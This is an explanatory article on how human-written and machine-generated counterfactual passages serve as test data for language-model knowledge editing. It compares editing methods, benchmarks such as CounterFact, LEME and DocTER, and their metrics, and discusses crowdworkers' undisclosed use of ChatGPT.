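# Human-written and synthetic counterfactual passages as test data for model editing

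## What a counterfactual passage tests in an edited model

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. Models contain errors and go out of date, and full retraining costs too much to repeat for each correction. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the British prime minister.

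Most studies test whether a model edit worked by asking the model short questions. Another way is to compare the model with a counterfactual passage, a text of a paragraph or more written as if the edit's new fact were true. Whether a person or a program writes the passage affects what the comparison measures.

### Edits and editing methods

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit is a request to replace the object o with a new object o*, such as Rome, giving (s, r, o*). A model that holds the original fact answers "Paris" when asked which city the tower is in, and the edit succeeds if the answer changes to "Rome". *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) also explains the notation with the Eiffel Tower.

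Test edits are often false on purpose. When edits are true corrections, unedited models often already give the right answer a high score, as *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) points out about an older test set. This makes it hard to tell what the edit contributed. A model is unlikely to have learned from ordinary text that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so if it starts to output "Rome", the edit is probably the cause.

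Five editing methods recur in the studies that use counterfactual passages. Fine-tuning, the simplest, continues the model's training on text that states the new fact. It tends to overfit when given a single example, so some versions limit how much the model's weights can change. MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced, trains small auxiliary networks to turn the weight change that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one.

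*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one middle layer of the model as a store of key-value pairs, in which the key represents a subject and the value represents the information stored about it. It inserts one new pair while changing the others as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and can insert thousands of facts at once.

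In-context knowledge editing (IKE) works through the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit lasts only as long as the prompt does. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) put the new fact into the prompt together with 32 worked examples. Some examples show how to repeat a new fact, some how to apply it to a reworded question, and some how to leave an unrelated answer unchanged.

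### The four short-form metrics

Four scores dominate the testing of these methods. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, call them short-form, because each looks only at the few words a model produces after a short prompt. For the Eiffel Tower edit, the prompts could look like this:

| Metric | Example prompt | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
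| Efficacy: does the edited prompt give the new object? | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Generalization: does a rewording give it too? | Which city do tourists visit to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality: do unrelated facts stay the same? | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |
| Portability: do the consequences follow? | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |

Efficacy is also called reliability, and locality is also called specificity. Papers also differ in what each criterion covers. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three criteria and includes questions whose answers depend logically on the edited fact under generality.

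Scoring also varies between papers. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines efficacy as the share of edits for which the new object, o*, is the model's most probable answer. Generalization is the same share measured on rewordings of the prompt, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited and unedited models agree. The ROME paper (Meng and colleagues) uses a less strict efficacy score. It counts an edit as successful whenever o* is more probable than the old object, o, or P(o*) > P(o), even if a third word is more probable than both.

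Every serious method scores about 99 out of 100 on efficacy and generalization, so these metrics are of little help in choosing between methods. On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false edits, ROME on GPT-J scored 99.9 on efficacy and 99.1 on generalization, but 78.9 on locality. Youssef and colleagues report corresponding scores of 100, 99.25 and 84.4 for IKE on the newer Llama 3 8B.

Portability is harder. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and IKE answered a little over half of such questions correctly. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) tested ten methods as successive edits accumulated, found that only one showed any portability, with a score of about 10, and attributed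 this to rote memorization of tokens. *The Future of Facts* (2026) still lists failure on logically entailed questions as a frequent problem with edits.

### What short answers miss

Even an edit that passes its portability questions can leave the model unable to write a sensible paragraph about the tower.

A short prompt usually contains the subject's name. ROME computes its key from the last token of that name (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the edit takes effect where the name appears. Jacques Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tested this by editing a model to change Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French. Prompts that named Bezos always produced French, but a prompt about "the founder of Amazon" produced Spanish.

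A second reason is that the metrics score each prompt separately, so two answers can both score well and still contradict each other. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, Thibodeau's model gave directions to the tower that led past the Colosseum. But when asked for the famous tower in Rome, it named the Colosseum, and when asked for the one in Paris, it still named the Eiffel Tower, once adding that it was in Rome. These were informal trials with a handful of prompts, mostly on the small model GPT-2, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limit. ROME's edits work in one direction, and reversing the sentence takes a second edit. IKE does much better, answering over 90% of reversed questions correctly in tests by Yao and colleagues.

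Longer passages can also go wrong in new ways, because each word the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Short-form scores cover too little text to catch these failures. Rosati and colleagues read 200 of the lowest-rated passages from edited models. In one, the model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. In another, it correctly placed Milan in Japan, as the edit required, but then drifted into describing Tokyo. Because these passages were chosen for their low ratings, they illustrate the kinds of failure but not how common each is.

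Letting the model write more can produce false successes if the test still just searches the text for the expected answer. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the prompt began "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then continued into a biography that said De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. The scoring method can also change how editors rank. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of four editors when the test compared the likelihoods of the old and new answers (0.866), but last when each word of the new answer had to be the model's top choice (0.312).

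Rosati and colleagues measured how well short-form scores predict the quality of longer text. The scores correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.17) with edit consistency, which is how far a passage reads as if the new fact were true. They had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.05) with freedom from self-contradiction or with factual consistency, which is how far a passage keeps the facts that held before the edit. Noise in the long-form ratings may partly explain the weak correlations, since human raters hardly agreed with one another about self-contradiction, but the results still give little support for inferring good paragraphs from good short answers.

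### Three uses of a counterfactual passage

A counterfactual passage for the running example might begin: "The Eiffel Tower is an iron tower in Rome, Italy. Gustave Eiffel's company completed it in 1889, and from the top visitors can see the Tiber." The edit changes the city, and the country and the river change because they follow from the city. The builder and the year stay the same. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) specifies only the city, so a person or a program had to decide the rest. The triple also doesn't specify whether the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, moves too.

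A counterfactual passage can serve as a reference for what a good answer looks like. Rosati and colleagues wrote articles as if the edits were true and had raters score them alongside the output of an edited model. The articles' scores show how well a competent writer does on the same task, which gives a scale for judging the model's scores. But a passage is only one of many acceptable answers, so an edited model that departs from it, for example by leaving the Champ de Mars in Paris, has not necessarily failed.

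A program can also do the comparing. Meng and colleagues score text from a ROME-edited model by its word overlap with reference texts about other subjects that share the new property. For the Eiffel Tower edit, the reference texts are articles about things that really are in Rome. These are not counterfactual passages, since every sentence in them is true and none mentions the tower. They can show whether the edited model uses the vocabulary of Rome, but not whether it still dates the tower to 1889. Rosati and colleagues found that this kind of score generally tracks human ratings poorly.

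Another use is to measure how probable the passage is under the edited model. Nobody asks the model to write anything. The tester feeds it the finished text and records the probability it gives to each token in turn. The usual summary is perplexity, a measure of how surprised the model is by a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens and lower values mean less surprise. The likelihood comparison in CounterFact is a miniature of this, with a single sentence in place of a passage: the tester scores the sentence once with the old object and once with the new one, and checks which the model finds more likely. With a whole passage, most tokens have nothing to do with the edit, and a plainly written text will have low perplexity whatever city it mentions. The number therefore means something only against a baseline, such as the same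 passage under the unedited model or a version of it set in Paris.

The remaining use of a counterfactual passage is to make the edit rather than to test it. An engineer can fine-tune a model on a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, or paste the passage into the prompt as a longer form of in-context editing.

Only the reference and the text whose probability is measured are test data, but the literature often does not distinguish the three uses. In a Wikipedia-based dataset from Mitchell and colleagues, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, the model must complete one passage with an altered continuation, which is the edit. A second, unrelated passage is used to check that the model's predictions there have not changed. Rosati and colleagues treat their own passages as a baseline. They gave GPT-4 nearly the same writing task, but they report its passages as the output of an editing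 method meant to approximate the best achievable performance.

The distinction matters most when the same passage is used for both training and testing. A model that assigns high probability to a passage it was trained on may have memorized the wording without learning anything usable about where the tower is. Efficacy has the same weakness on a small scale, because it is measured with the prompt used to make the edit. The other metrics exist for this reason, and for the same reason a test passage should be one that the editing method has not used.

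### Where passages come from

Six sources supply these texts. In order of how much a person contributes to the individual passage, they are:

1. An expert, usually a researcher who knows what the edit is supposed to test, writes it from scratch.
2. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, writes it to a set of instructions.
3. A researcher picks an existing human text that its author wrote for some other purpose, such as a Wikipedia article.
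4. A person writes a template once, for instance "[subject] is in the city of [object]", and a program fills it in for thousands of edits.
5. A program substitutes names in a real passage, replacing every "Paris" with "Rome". The sentences are still a person's work, but unless someone checks the result, the Seine now flows through Rome.
6. A language model writes the whole passage from a prompt.

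The order is approximate because people can check text they did not write. For example, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 draft their portability questions, then had human evaluators verify the facts and wording.

Few studies directly compare human-written and synthetic counterfactual passages. Rosati and colleagues come closest, but their human-written baseline covers only 12 edits. Their human raters saw those passages next to text from an edited and an unedited model, but never next to synthetic passages for the same edits. The other evidence comes from studies that vary one factor at a time, such as the instructions, the naturalness of the text or the range of related facts it mentions.

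## How people write passages as if an edit were true

### Choosing the topics and the facts

Rosati and colleagues call their test LEME, for long-form evaluation of model editing. People wrote its baseline passages, but a program chose the topics and listed the facts to include.

Each edit in LEME has a subject passage about the thing the edit changes, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a related passage about something closely connected to it, such as the Champ de Mars. Comparing the two can reveal contradictions that would not appear in a single passage, such as the tower being in Rome in one and in Paris in the other.

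The program finds the related entity by searching Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in a form close to (subject, relation, object) triples. It collects every entity linked directly to both the subject and the old object (for the Eiffel Tower edit, the tower and Paris), then keeps the one that shares the most properties with those two. A close connection makes the related passage a harder test, because the edit may change facts about the related entity too.

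The program then looks up the true properties of both entities and writes a prompt for each, listing the names of the properties but not their values. One pair is Ramon Magsaysay, a former president of the Philippines, and his son. The father's prompt calls for an essay on his manner of death, place of burial, child, political party, citizenship, position held and occupation. If the prompt also gave "Philippines" as his citizenship, a model could copy it, and the essay would not show whether the edit had damaged that fact.

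The paper's own authors wrote the human passages, and they received the true values together with the prompts. They were instructed to write an informative article about each entity "as if the edit was true" and to discuss every property on the list. A writer therefore didn't have to remember where Magsaysay is buried, whereas an edited model does. The human baseline shows how well someone can fit one false fact into a set of true ones when they can see the true ones. If the human passages keep more facts than the model's, part of the difference comes from the writers having been given those facts.

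The program produced 3,867 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE, an older collection of facts in question-and-answer form. The authors wrote 24 passages for 12 edits they drew at random from CounterFact, which cover about one in 600 of the prompt pairs. All 24 passages describe deliberately false edits, so the baseline doesn't show how people write up an edit that corrects a real error.

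### A jazz musician becomes an opera singer

Rosati and colleagues print one example pair of passages alongside the writers' instructions. It concerns Olu Dara, an American jazz cornetist and singer. The edit changes his genre from jazz to opera, and the related entity is his 1998 album, *In the World: From Natchez to New York*.

The subject prompt lists 11 properties, and the writer's paragraph has five sentences. Checking one against the other gives this result:

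| Requested property | What the paragraph contains |
|---|---|
| Place of birth | Natchez, Mississippi |
| Occupation | Opera singer and jazz musician |
| Religion or worldview | Muslim, member of the Nation of Islam |
| Instrument | Guitar and trumpet |
| Genre | Opera, with jazz alongside it |
| Child | Nas |
| Relationship to the album | Lead role, as a tenor, in an opera with the album's title |
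| Given name | Only as part of "Olu Dara" |
| Sex or gender | Only through "he" and "father" |
| Country of citizenship | Missing, though the birthplace suggests it |
| Record label | Missing |

The writer states seven properties outright, implies two and leaves out two. That is 64% of the list, or 82% counting the implied ones, although the instructions called for all of them. The writer probably left out the label by oversight, because Atlantic Records appears twice in the companion paragraph about the album. If an edited model had left out the label, a reader might well have blamed the edit.

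The writer also had to decide what becomes of Dara's jazz career, and kept it. In the paragraph, he is an opera singer as well as a jazz musician, still best known for "jazz guitar and trumpet skills", and the album is now an opera. The companion paragraph calls it a "jazz opera". This inventive solution explains how a man with a trumpet and a jazz record could also have an operatic career. But the edit was supposed to replace jazz with opera, and the passage still contains the old fact.

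Other writers could also treat the edit as true but write different passages. One might take the request literally and make Dara an American tenor who has never played jazz, but would then have to decide whether the tenor still plays the trumpet and what kind of record Atlantic released in 1998. Another might change as little as possible, writing that Dara performs opera but leaving the album a jazz album, because the edit is only about Dara.

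The paragraph about the album covers all four properties on its list but gets a producer wrong. The writer credits Dara and his son Nas, whereas Yves Beauvais and Dara produced the album and Nas performs on one track. Making Dara an opera singer gives no reason to replace Beauvais with Nas. In an edited model's output, this would count as factual drift, a change to a fact that the edit gave no reason to change. The producer was not among the listed properties, so a rater who checked the passage against the list would have missed the mistake.

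This pair shows that a human-written passage needs checking before it can serve as a standard, even when the writer has the facts available. One pair is too few to estimate how often the other passages have such faults.

### Crowdworkers rewrite the endings of stories

The largest comparable body of human writing comes from outside model editing. For *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rewrite the endings of short stories to fit a change in one event. The resulting dataset, TimeTravel, has 29,849 of these endings.

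The stories are five sentences long and come from an existing collection that other crowdworkers wrote. The first sentence sets the scene, the second adds a circumstance and the last three tell what happened. The work had two steps:

1. One worker replaced the second sentence with a contrary one. It had to stay on topic, fit the opening sentence and make at least one of the last three sentences impossible or inappropriate.
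2. A different worker first checked that the new sentence met those conditions. If it did, this worker changed the last three sentences as little as possible until the story made sense again. If it didn't, the worker rewrote the sentence and the ending went to someone else.

In one story, Ana wants her baby girl to have pierced ears, takes her to a studio, puts tiny diamond studs in the piercings and loves the earrings. The first worker wrote instead that Ana disliked the idea of piercing. The second worker had her stay away from the studio and put tiny diamond stickers on the baby's ears, and she "loved the fake earrings". The second worker invented the stickers, which made it possible to keep most of the original ending.

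A language model that Qin and colleagues trained on the workers' endings handled another story less well. In the original, a boy trips over another player in a soccer match. In the edited version, he takes up the guitar instead. The model had him trip over the guitar during the song, after which "the other person was mad", and finish by playing the best song of his life. The ending clearly puts new words into an old plot that no longer suits them. The model was a version of GPT-2, so the example isn't evidence of what current models can do.

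Qin and colleagues gave a qualification test of three trial tasks, open only to workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks and had an acceptance rate of at least 99%. They collected three new endings for each story in the development set and four for each in the test set, whereas LEME has one human version of each passage. Having several versions matters because writers can disagree about what should change, as the Dara example shows.

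Other workers then rated 100 of the human endings from 1 to 3 on three questions. The endings averaged 2.83 for fitting the opening sentence, 2.55 for staying close to the original plot and 2.52 for fitting the changed event. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best of 14 models averaged only 2.07 on the changed event, but several models scored higher than the human writers on the plot question, up to 2.69. Qin and colleagues suspect that these models were copying or paraphrasing the old ending, which keeps the plot intact and ignores the change.

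Automatic scores rewarded the same behavior. On BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with reference texts, the human endings scored 65 and the models trained on human endings scored 77 to 80. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated negatively (−0.18) with how well an ending respected the changed event. Counting shared words can therefore mislead even with a large set of human passages, because a minimal rewrite keeps most of the original words and the test is about the few that change.

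TimeTravel applies only partly to model editing. Its characters are fictional, so a worker can keep everything consistent by rereading five sentences, and no outside record contradicts the result. Someone writing as if the Eiffel Tower had moved has to deal with facts that aren't on the page. But the dataset shows that ordinary people can write counterfactual text in quantity if the task is short, they are told to change little, and a second person checks the premise.

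### What the writing costs

Qin and colleagues paid $0.24 for each changed event and $0.36 for each new ending. At those rates, the 29,849 endings cost roughly $18,000 before fees. Each ending is three short sentences, and the workers started from the original text. LEME's writers composed whole paragraphs from a list of facts. This takes longer and requires more care, which helps explain why they stopped at 12 edits. With so few edits, one writer's habits, such as blending the old fact with the new, can affect the whole baseline.

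Rosati and colleagues wrote LEME's human passages themselves, and they report that they expected those passages to score highest in every category. Student volunteers filled in the rating survey, but four of the authors separately judged whether passages from all three sources, including their own, supported or contradicted particular facts. The human baseline therefore represents well-informed writers who knew the criteria, and a stranger given the same prompts might do worse. None of this suggests that anyone biased the results.

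Crowdworkers seem well suited to writing these passages because they are numerous and have no stake in the hypothesis. Since late 2022, however, they may have used ChatGPT to write passages that are supposed to be human-written.

### When the human writer uses a language model

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when they summarized research abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated the share at about a third on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. When the team told workers directly not to use language models and showed them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text, the estimate fell from 28% to 16%.

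In the follow-up, summaries that a classifier labeled as machine-written were much more alike than the others, with a homogeneity score of 45.6 against 27.1. They also kept more of the keywords that carried essential information (40% against 31%). If the same held for counterfactual passages, a baseline that workers wrote with a model's help would probably cover more of the requested properties and show less of the variety in how people resolve an edit.

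Later estimates depend heavily on the detection method. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked language models to judge whether answers to open-ended survey questions were machine-written. Their best detector flagged about 31% of answers in three surveys from 2023 and 2024. It also flagged about 6% in four surveys from 2021, presumably in error, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. Two other detectors flagged more than 40% of the 2021 answers, so they are useless for deciding who wrote a particular passage.

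In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) identified AI use from what workers had typed into ChatGPT rather than with text detectors. They matched the chat histories donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users with those users' 712,930 submissions on Prolific. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

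Sehgal and colleagues point out that the 1% and the earlier 30% are compatible, because help from a language model can be common in some kinds of task and rare overall. Their average covers every kind of study, including ones where people only click on ratings. Studies also differ in what they count. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) treats a whole survey as affected if a language model helped with a single open-ended answer. The summarizing experiments are the closer match for counterfactual passages, since both tasks are laborious for a person and quick for a model, but those estimates are now three years old. Workers also risk little by getting help. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm for 60 assisted submissions that the instructions prohibited AI and that a payment decision had followed, and every worker was paid.

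If crowdworkers used a language model without disclosing it, human-written and synthetic passages would look more similar than they are. Suppose passages written by people score one point higher on some scale than synthetic ones. If a model wrote 30% of the supposedly human passages, and these score like other synthetic passages, the measured difference shrinks to 0.7 points. At 1%, it would be 0.99, too small a change to notice. A study that found no difference between crowdsourced and synthetic passages would therefore need to show who wrote the crowdsourced ones.

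Researchers who collect such text are aware of the problem but handle it inconsistently. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of language-model use in their data. Just over half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, while six kept at least some of them with no label or other special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

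The boundary between human-written and synthetic text is also becoming harder to draw. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text counts as synthetic if its author used a spellchecker, and many of the researchers in the 2026 survey would let workers use a model to polish their grammar. For a counterfactual passage, it matters most who decided what else changes when the tower moves to Rome. If a worker made those decisions, the passage still contains a person's judgment about the edit, even if a model tidied the sentences. A passage belongs with the synthetic ones if the model made the decisions and the worker only corrected punctuation.

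One respondent to that survey prefers a small in-house group whose answers the researcher can check at random. For counterfactual passages, the group could be supervised writers who don't know the hypothesis. That would deal with the main weakness of LEME's baseline and with undisclosed model use, but the cost per passage would probably keep the number of passages small.

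## How programs and language models produce the passages

A program can produce text for thousands of edits with almost no effort, whereas LEME covers only 12. A template produces a single sentence, so nobody has to decide what else changes with the edit. When a language model generates a whole passage from a prompt, its output determines those other changes.

### Templates and reference texts

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, each with one false fact and the prompts for testing it. In their sample record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The program makes a record in six steps:

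1. Take a true fact from ParaRel, an older collection that pairs facts with hand-written sentence templates.
2. Draw a false object at random from those that ParaRel lists for the same relation, here Glasgow.
3. Put the subject into one template to make the edit prompt ("The headquarters of Gazi University is in") and into two others to make paraphrase prompts, which test generalization.
4. Search Wikidata for other things that share the old property and make ten neighborhood prompts about them, which test locality. The Turkish Red Crescent, for example, should stay in Ankara.
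5. Add ten generation prompts from a set that people wrote for the relation, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by restaurants including". The sample record has three different ones, repeated because the model's continuations vary between attempts.
6. Collect Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property, here a headquarters in Glasgow.

Choosing neighbors deliberately made the locality test much more sensitive. The older zsRE dataset tests locality with a randomly chosen unrelated fact, and five editing methods all scored between 23 and 25 on that test. On CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, the same methods scored between 31 and 75.

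Meng and colleagues describe the paraphrase prompts as templates with the subject filled in, and the two in the sample record fit that description. But Wu, Wang and colleagues, who reused CounterFact's prompts in a benchmark called DocTER, found unrelated text in the paraphrase queries. This text affected editors that look up the new fact in a store of documents. The lookup found the right document 89.5% of the time without the unrelated text and 62.1% with it, so a low paraphrase score can result from that text as well as from poor generalization. ROME also puts random text in front of its prompts, but it does this when making an edit, and the text is not part of the dataset.

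Templates also produce ambiguous sentences when a name means something different outside its database. One CounterFact edit has the musician Frank Jakobsen "play pastoral". In Wikidata, "pastoral" is a kind of music, but the prompt doesn't mention music, so the sentence can reasonably be read in other ways. Edited versions of GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes, and one edited version of GPT-J had Jakobsen grazing livestock in meadows.

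The Wikipedia articles from step 6 serve as the reference for CounterFact's consistency score. The program has the edited model continue the generation prompts, then turns its text and the articles into lists of word weights called TF-IDF vectors. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere:

weight = (frequency of the word in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

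The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a · b / (|a| |b|). It is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Meng and colleagues report it multiplied by 100.

These articles are about other subjects, which may be of quite different kinds, so a model can raise its score by describing the edited subject as if it were one of them. Meng and colleagues saw a similar change, which they call essence drift. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, one model described the island as a university campus with the University of Edinburgh's medical school on it. They note that such drift is hard to detect with numbers. It could well raise a score based on Scottish vocabulary.

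The results suggest the same weakness. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 31.9, plain fine-tuning 40.5 and ROME 41.9. Fine-tuning nearly matched ROME even though it kept only 40% of the neighboring facts right, compared with 75% for ROME.

### Replacing a name throughout a real text

A program can get a full passage about the right subject by taking a real article and replacing the old object with the new one. In this constructed example, the program replaces "Paris" with "Rome":

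| Original sentence | After substitution | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of France. | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the capital of France. | Rome is in the wrong country. |
| It opened in 1889 for a world's fair in Paris. | It opened in 1889 for a world's fair in Rome. | The fair has moved too, which the edit may or may not require. |
| Gustave Eiffel died in Paris in 1923. | Gustave Eiffel died in Rome in 1923. | The edit gave no reason to change this. |
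| Many visitors walk on to the Louvre. | Many visitors walk on to the Louvre. | The walk now runs from Rome to Paris. |
| Many Parisians hated it at first. | Many Romeians hated it at first. | The program matched part of a word. |

The program changed too much in some of these sentences and too little in the one about the Louvre. A longer list of replacements, such as Italy for France and the Tiber for the Seine, would help. But someone has to decide on each entry, and no list would let the program distinguish a "Paris" that should change from one that should stay, like the one in the sentence about Eiffel's death.

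A passage made by replacing every "Paris" with "Rome" is a poor reference, because a damaged model that writes "Rome" everywhere would match it better than an edited model that correctly leaves Eiffel's death in Paris. Substitution is more useful for measuring probability. Once someone has corrected the country, the two versions of the first sentence differ only in what the edit changes. If the edited model assigns the Rome version a higher probability, the difference can't come from style or length.

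### Passages from a prompted language model

Language models can avoid the crudest of these errors because they write the passage around the new fact. Three benchmarks supply most of the examples here, and all of them use the text mainly to make the edit:

| Benchmark | Text | Use of the text | How the benchmark tests the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocTER | 3,000 English and 1,000 Chinese news-style documents by ChatGPT | Edit input | CounterFact prompts, plus reasoning questions and translations by ChatGPT |
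| AKEW, invented facts | 1,411 Wikipedia-style paragraphs by ChatGPT | Edit input | Short prompts and multi-step questions |
| AKEW, real updates | 1,067 texts from Wikipedia | Edit input | Short prompts |
| UnKEBench | 1,000 counterfactual texts | Edit input and reference answer | The original question, a paraphrase and detailed sub-questions |

Wu, Wang and colleagues built DocTER by taking edits from CounterFact and asking ChatGPT to write a press release about each "hypothetical fact", with supporting evidence and in the style of *The Guardian*. The English documents average 370 tokens. ChatGPT then judged whether each document conveyed the fact, and the team regenerated the roughly 7% that failed. Three of the researchers checked whether each document contained the fact, contradicted it anywhere and was readable. They kept only documents that all three approved, and 74% of the originals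 needed no revision. Even if the other 26% include all the documents regenerated earlier, the reviewers objected to about 19% of the documents after ChatGPT had passed them.

The word "hypothetical" may explain a weakness in one document the team prints. The edit makes Ivanka Trump a Canadian, but ChatGPT wrote that she "may hold Canadian citizenship" through her mother and then discussed her "potential dual citizenship". The text never states the new fact, and it allows that she is still American. LEME's human writer also kept Olu Dara's jazz career, but that passage did state that he was an opera singer. If a model reads the document about Trump and still answers "American", the document may be the cause.

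Editing generally worked better when more sentences in a document mentioned both the subject and the new object of the edited fact. Fine-tuning and MEMIT also did much better on the 200 documents where the new object came latest than on the 200 where it came earliest. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to models learning to predict each word from the words before it, which links a late mention to more of the text. ChatGPT had no instructions about where to put the new object, so a comparison of editing methods on DocTER depends partly on how ChatGPT tends to write.

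*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to write a Wikipedia-style paragraph about a given fact, telling it to ignore whether the fact was correct. The paragraph had to keep the fact's subject and object and not contradict the fact. In the prompt's one worked example, Iveco, an Italian maker of trucks and buses, produces the iPhone 5. The example includes Iveco's real business and the phone's real connector and chip, but does not explain why a truck company makes phones.

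The researchers chose ChatGPT over human writers because they expected people to introduce subjective bias and mistakes, since the task is counterintuitive and requires detailed background knowledge. The Dara passages support the concern about mistakes. But ChatGPT's paragraphs also contain mistakes, and all 1,411 share the tendencies of a single model.

ChatGPT checked whether each paragraph conveyed its fact, and people then removed those that did not. This check catches open disagreement but misses other errors, as two of the published paragraphs show:

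- One edit changes the original language of *Stacked*, an American sitcom, from English to Tamil. ChatGPT described Stacked as a question-and-answer website that a team of programmers had developed in Tamil. The paragraph conveys the fact but is about the wrong thing.
- Another moves the science series *Nova* from PBS to the History channel. ChatGPT kept the true premiere date of 1974, about two decades before that channel existed.

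### ChatGPT's paragraphs against Wikipedia's

AKEW also includes WikiUpdate, a set of real updates that allows a rough comparison of generated and human-written text as edit input. Wu, Pan and colleagues searched Wikidata for facts that had changed since April 2021, such as Rishi Sunak becoming the British prime minister. For each fact, they joined the opening summaries of the Wikipedia articles about the subject and the object, using up to ten sentences from each. As before, ChatGPT and then people removed texts that did not convey the update.

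The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded when the editor received a bare triple and when it received text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model and method | Invented fact, triple | Invented fact, ChatGPT text | Real update, triple | Real update, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, IKE | 79.2 | 72.7 | 97.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 99.1 | 76.1 |
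| Mistral 7B, IKE | 95.2 | 75.3 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, LoRA | 91.6 | 19.3 | 67.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 91.5 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B, LoRA | 90.9 | 5.9 | 25.9 | 0.0 |

In every row, editing with text is harder than editing with a triple. ROME and MEMIT can't use text directly because they need a named subject to locate. When ROME used triples that ChatGPT had extracted from the paragraphs about invented facts, its success rate on GPT-J fell from 99.6% to 16.7%.

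The comparison between the two kinds of text is less clear. Wu, Pan and colleagues conclude that real updates are harder, and the LoRA results support this. IKE, however, did worse with Wikipedia text than with ChatGPT's on GPT-2 XL, about the same on GPT-J and much better on Mistral.

The two sets differ in at least four ways besides who wrote them. The Wikipedia texts are 2.7 times as long on average, and ChatGPT extracted 14.4 triples from each, compared with 6.2 from each of its own paragraphs, so the edited fact appears among more facts. The Wikipedia updates are also true, and Mistral's training data extends past April 2021, so it may already include some of them. This probably explains part of Mistral's 92%. Wu, Pan and colleagues suggest that text from a language model is easier for in-context methods to process. That may be so, but testing it would require ChatGPT and Wikipedia versions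 of the same updates at the same length.

### UnKEBench and its successors

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) created UnKEBench in *Everything is Editable* for facts that don't fit in a triple. One of its questions, about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, has a paragraph as its answer. The 1,000 texts come from ConflictQA, a benchmark that separates what a model has memorized from claims that contradict it (*AnyEdit*, 2025). ChatGPT wrote the questions, their paraphrases and the sub-questions.

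UnKEBench uses the same passage for editing and for testing. Deng and colleagues' editing method adjusts the model until the passage becomes a highly probable answer to the main question. In the test, the model answers that question again. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) compares the answer with the passage using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. A high score on the main question could therefore mean that the model recites the passage well. The sub-questions are more informative because answering them requires individual facts from the passage rather than its wording.

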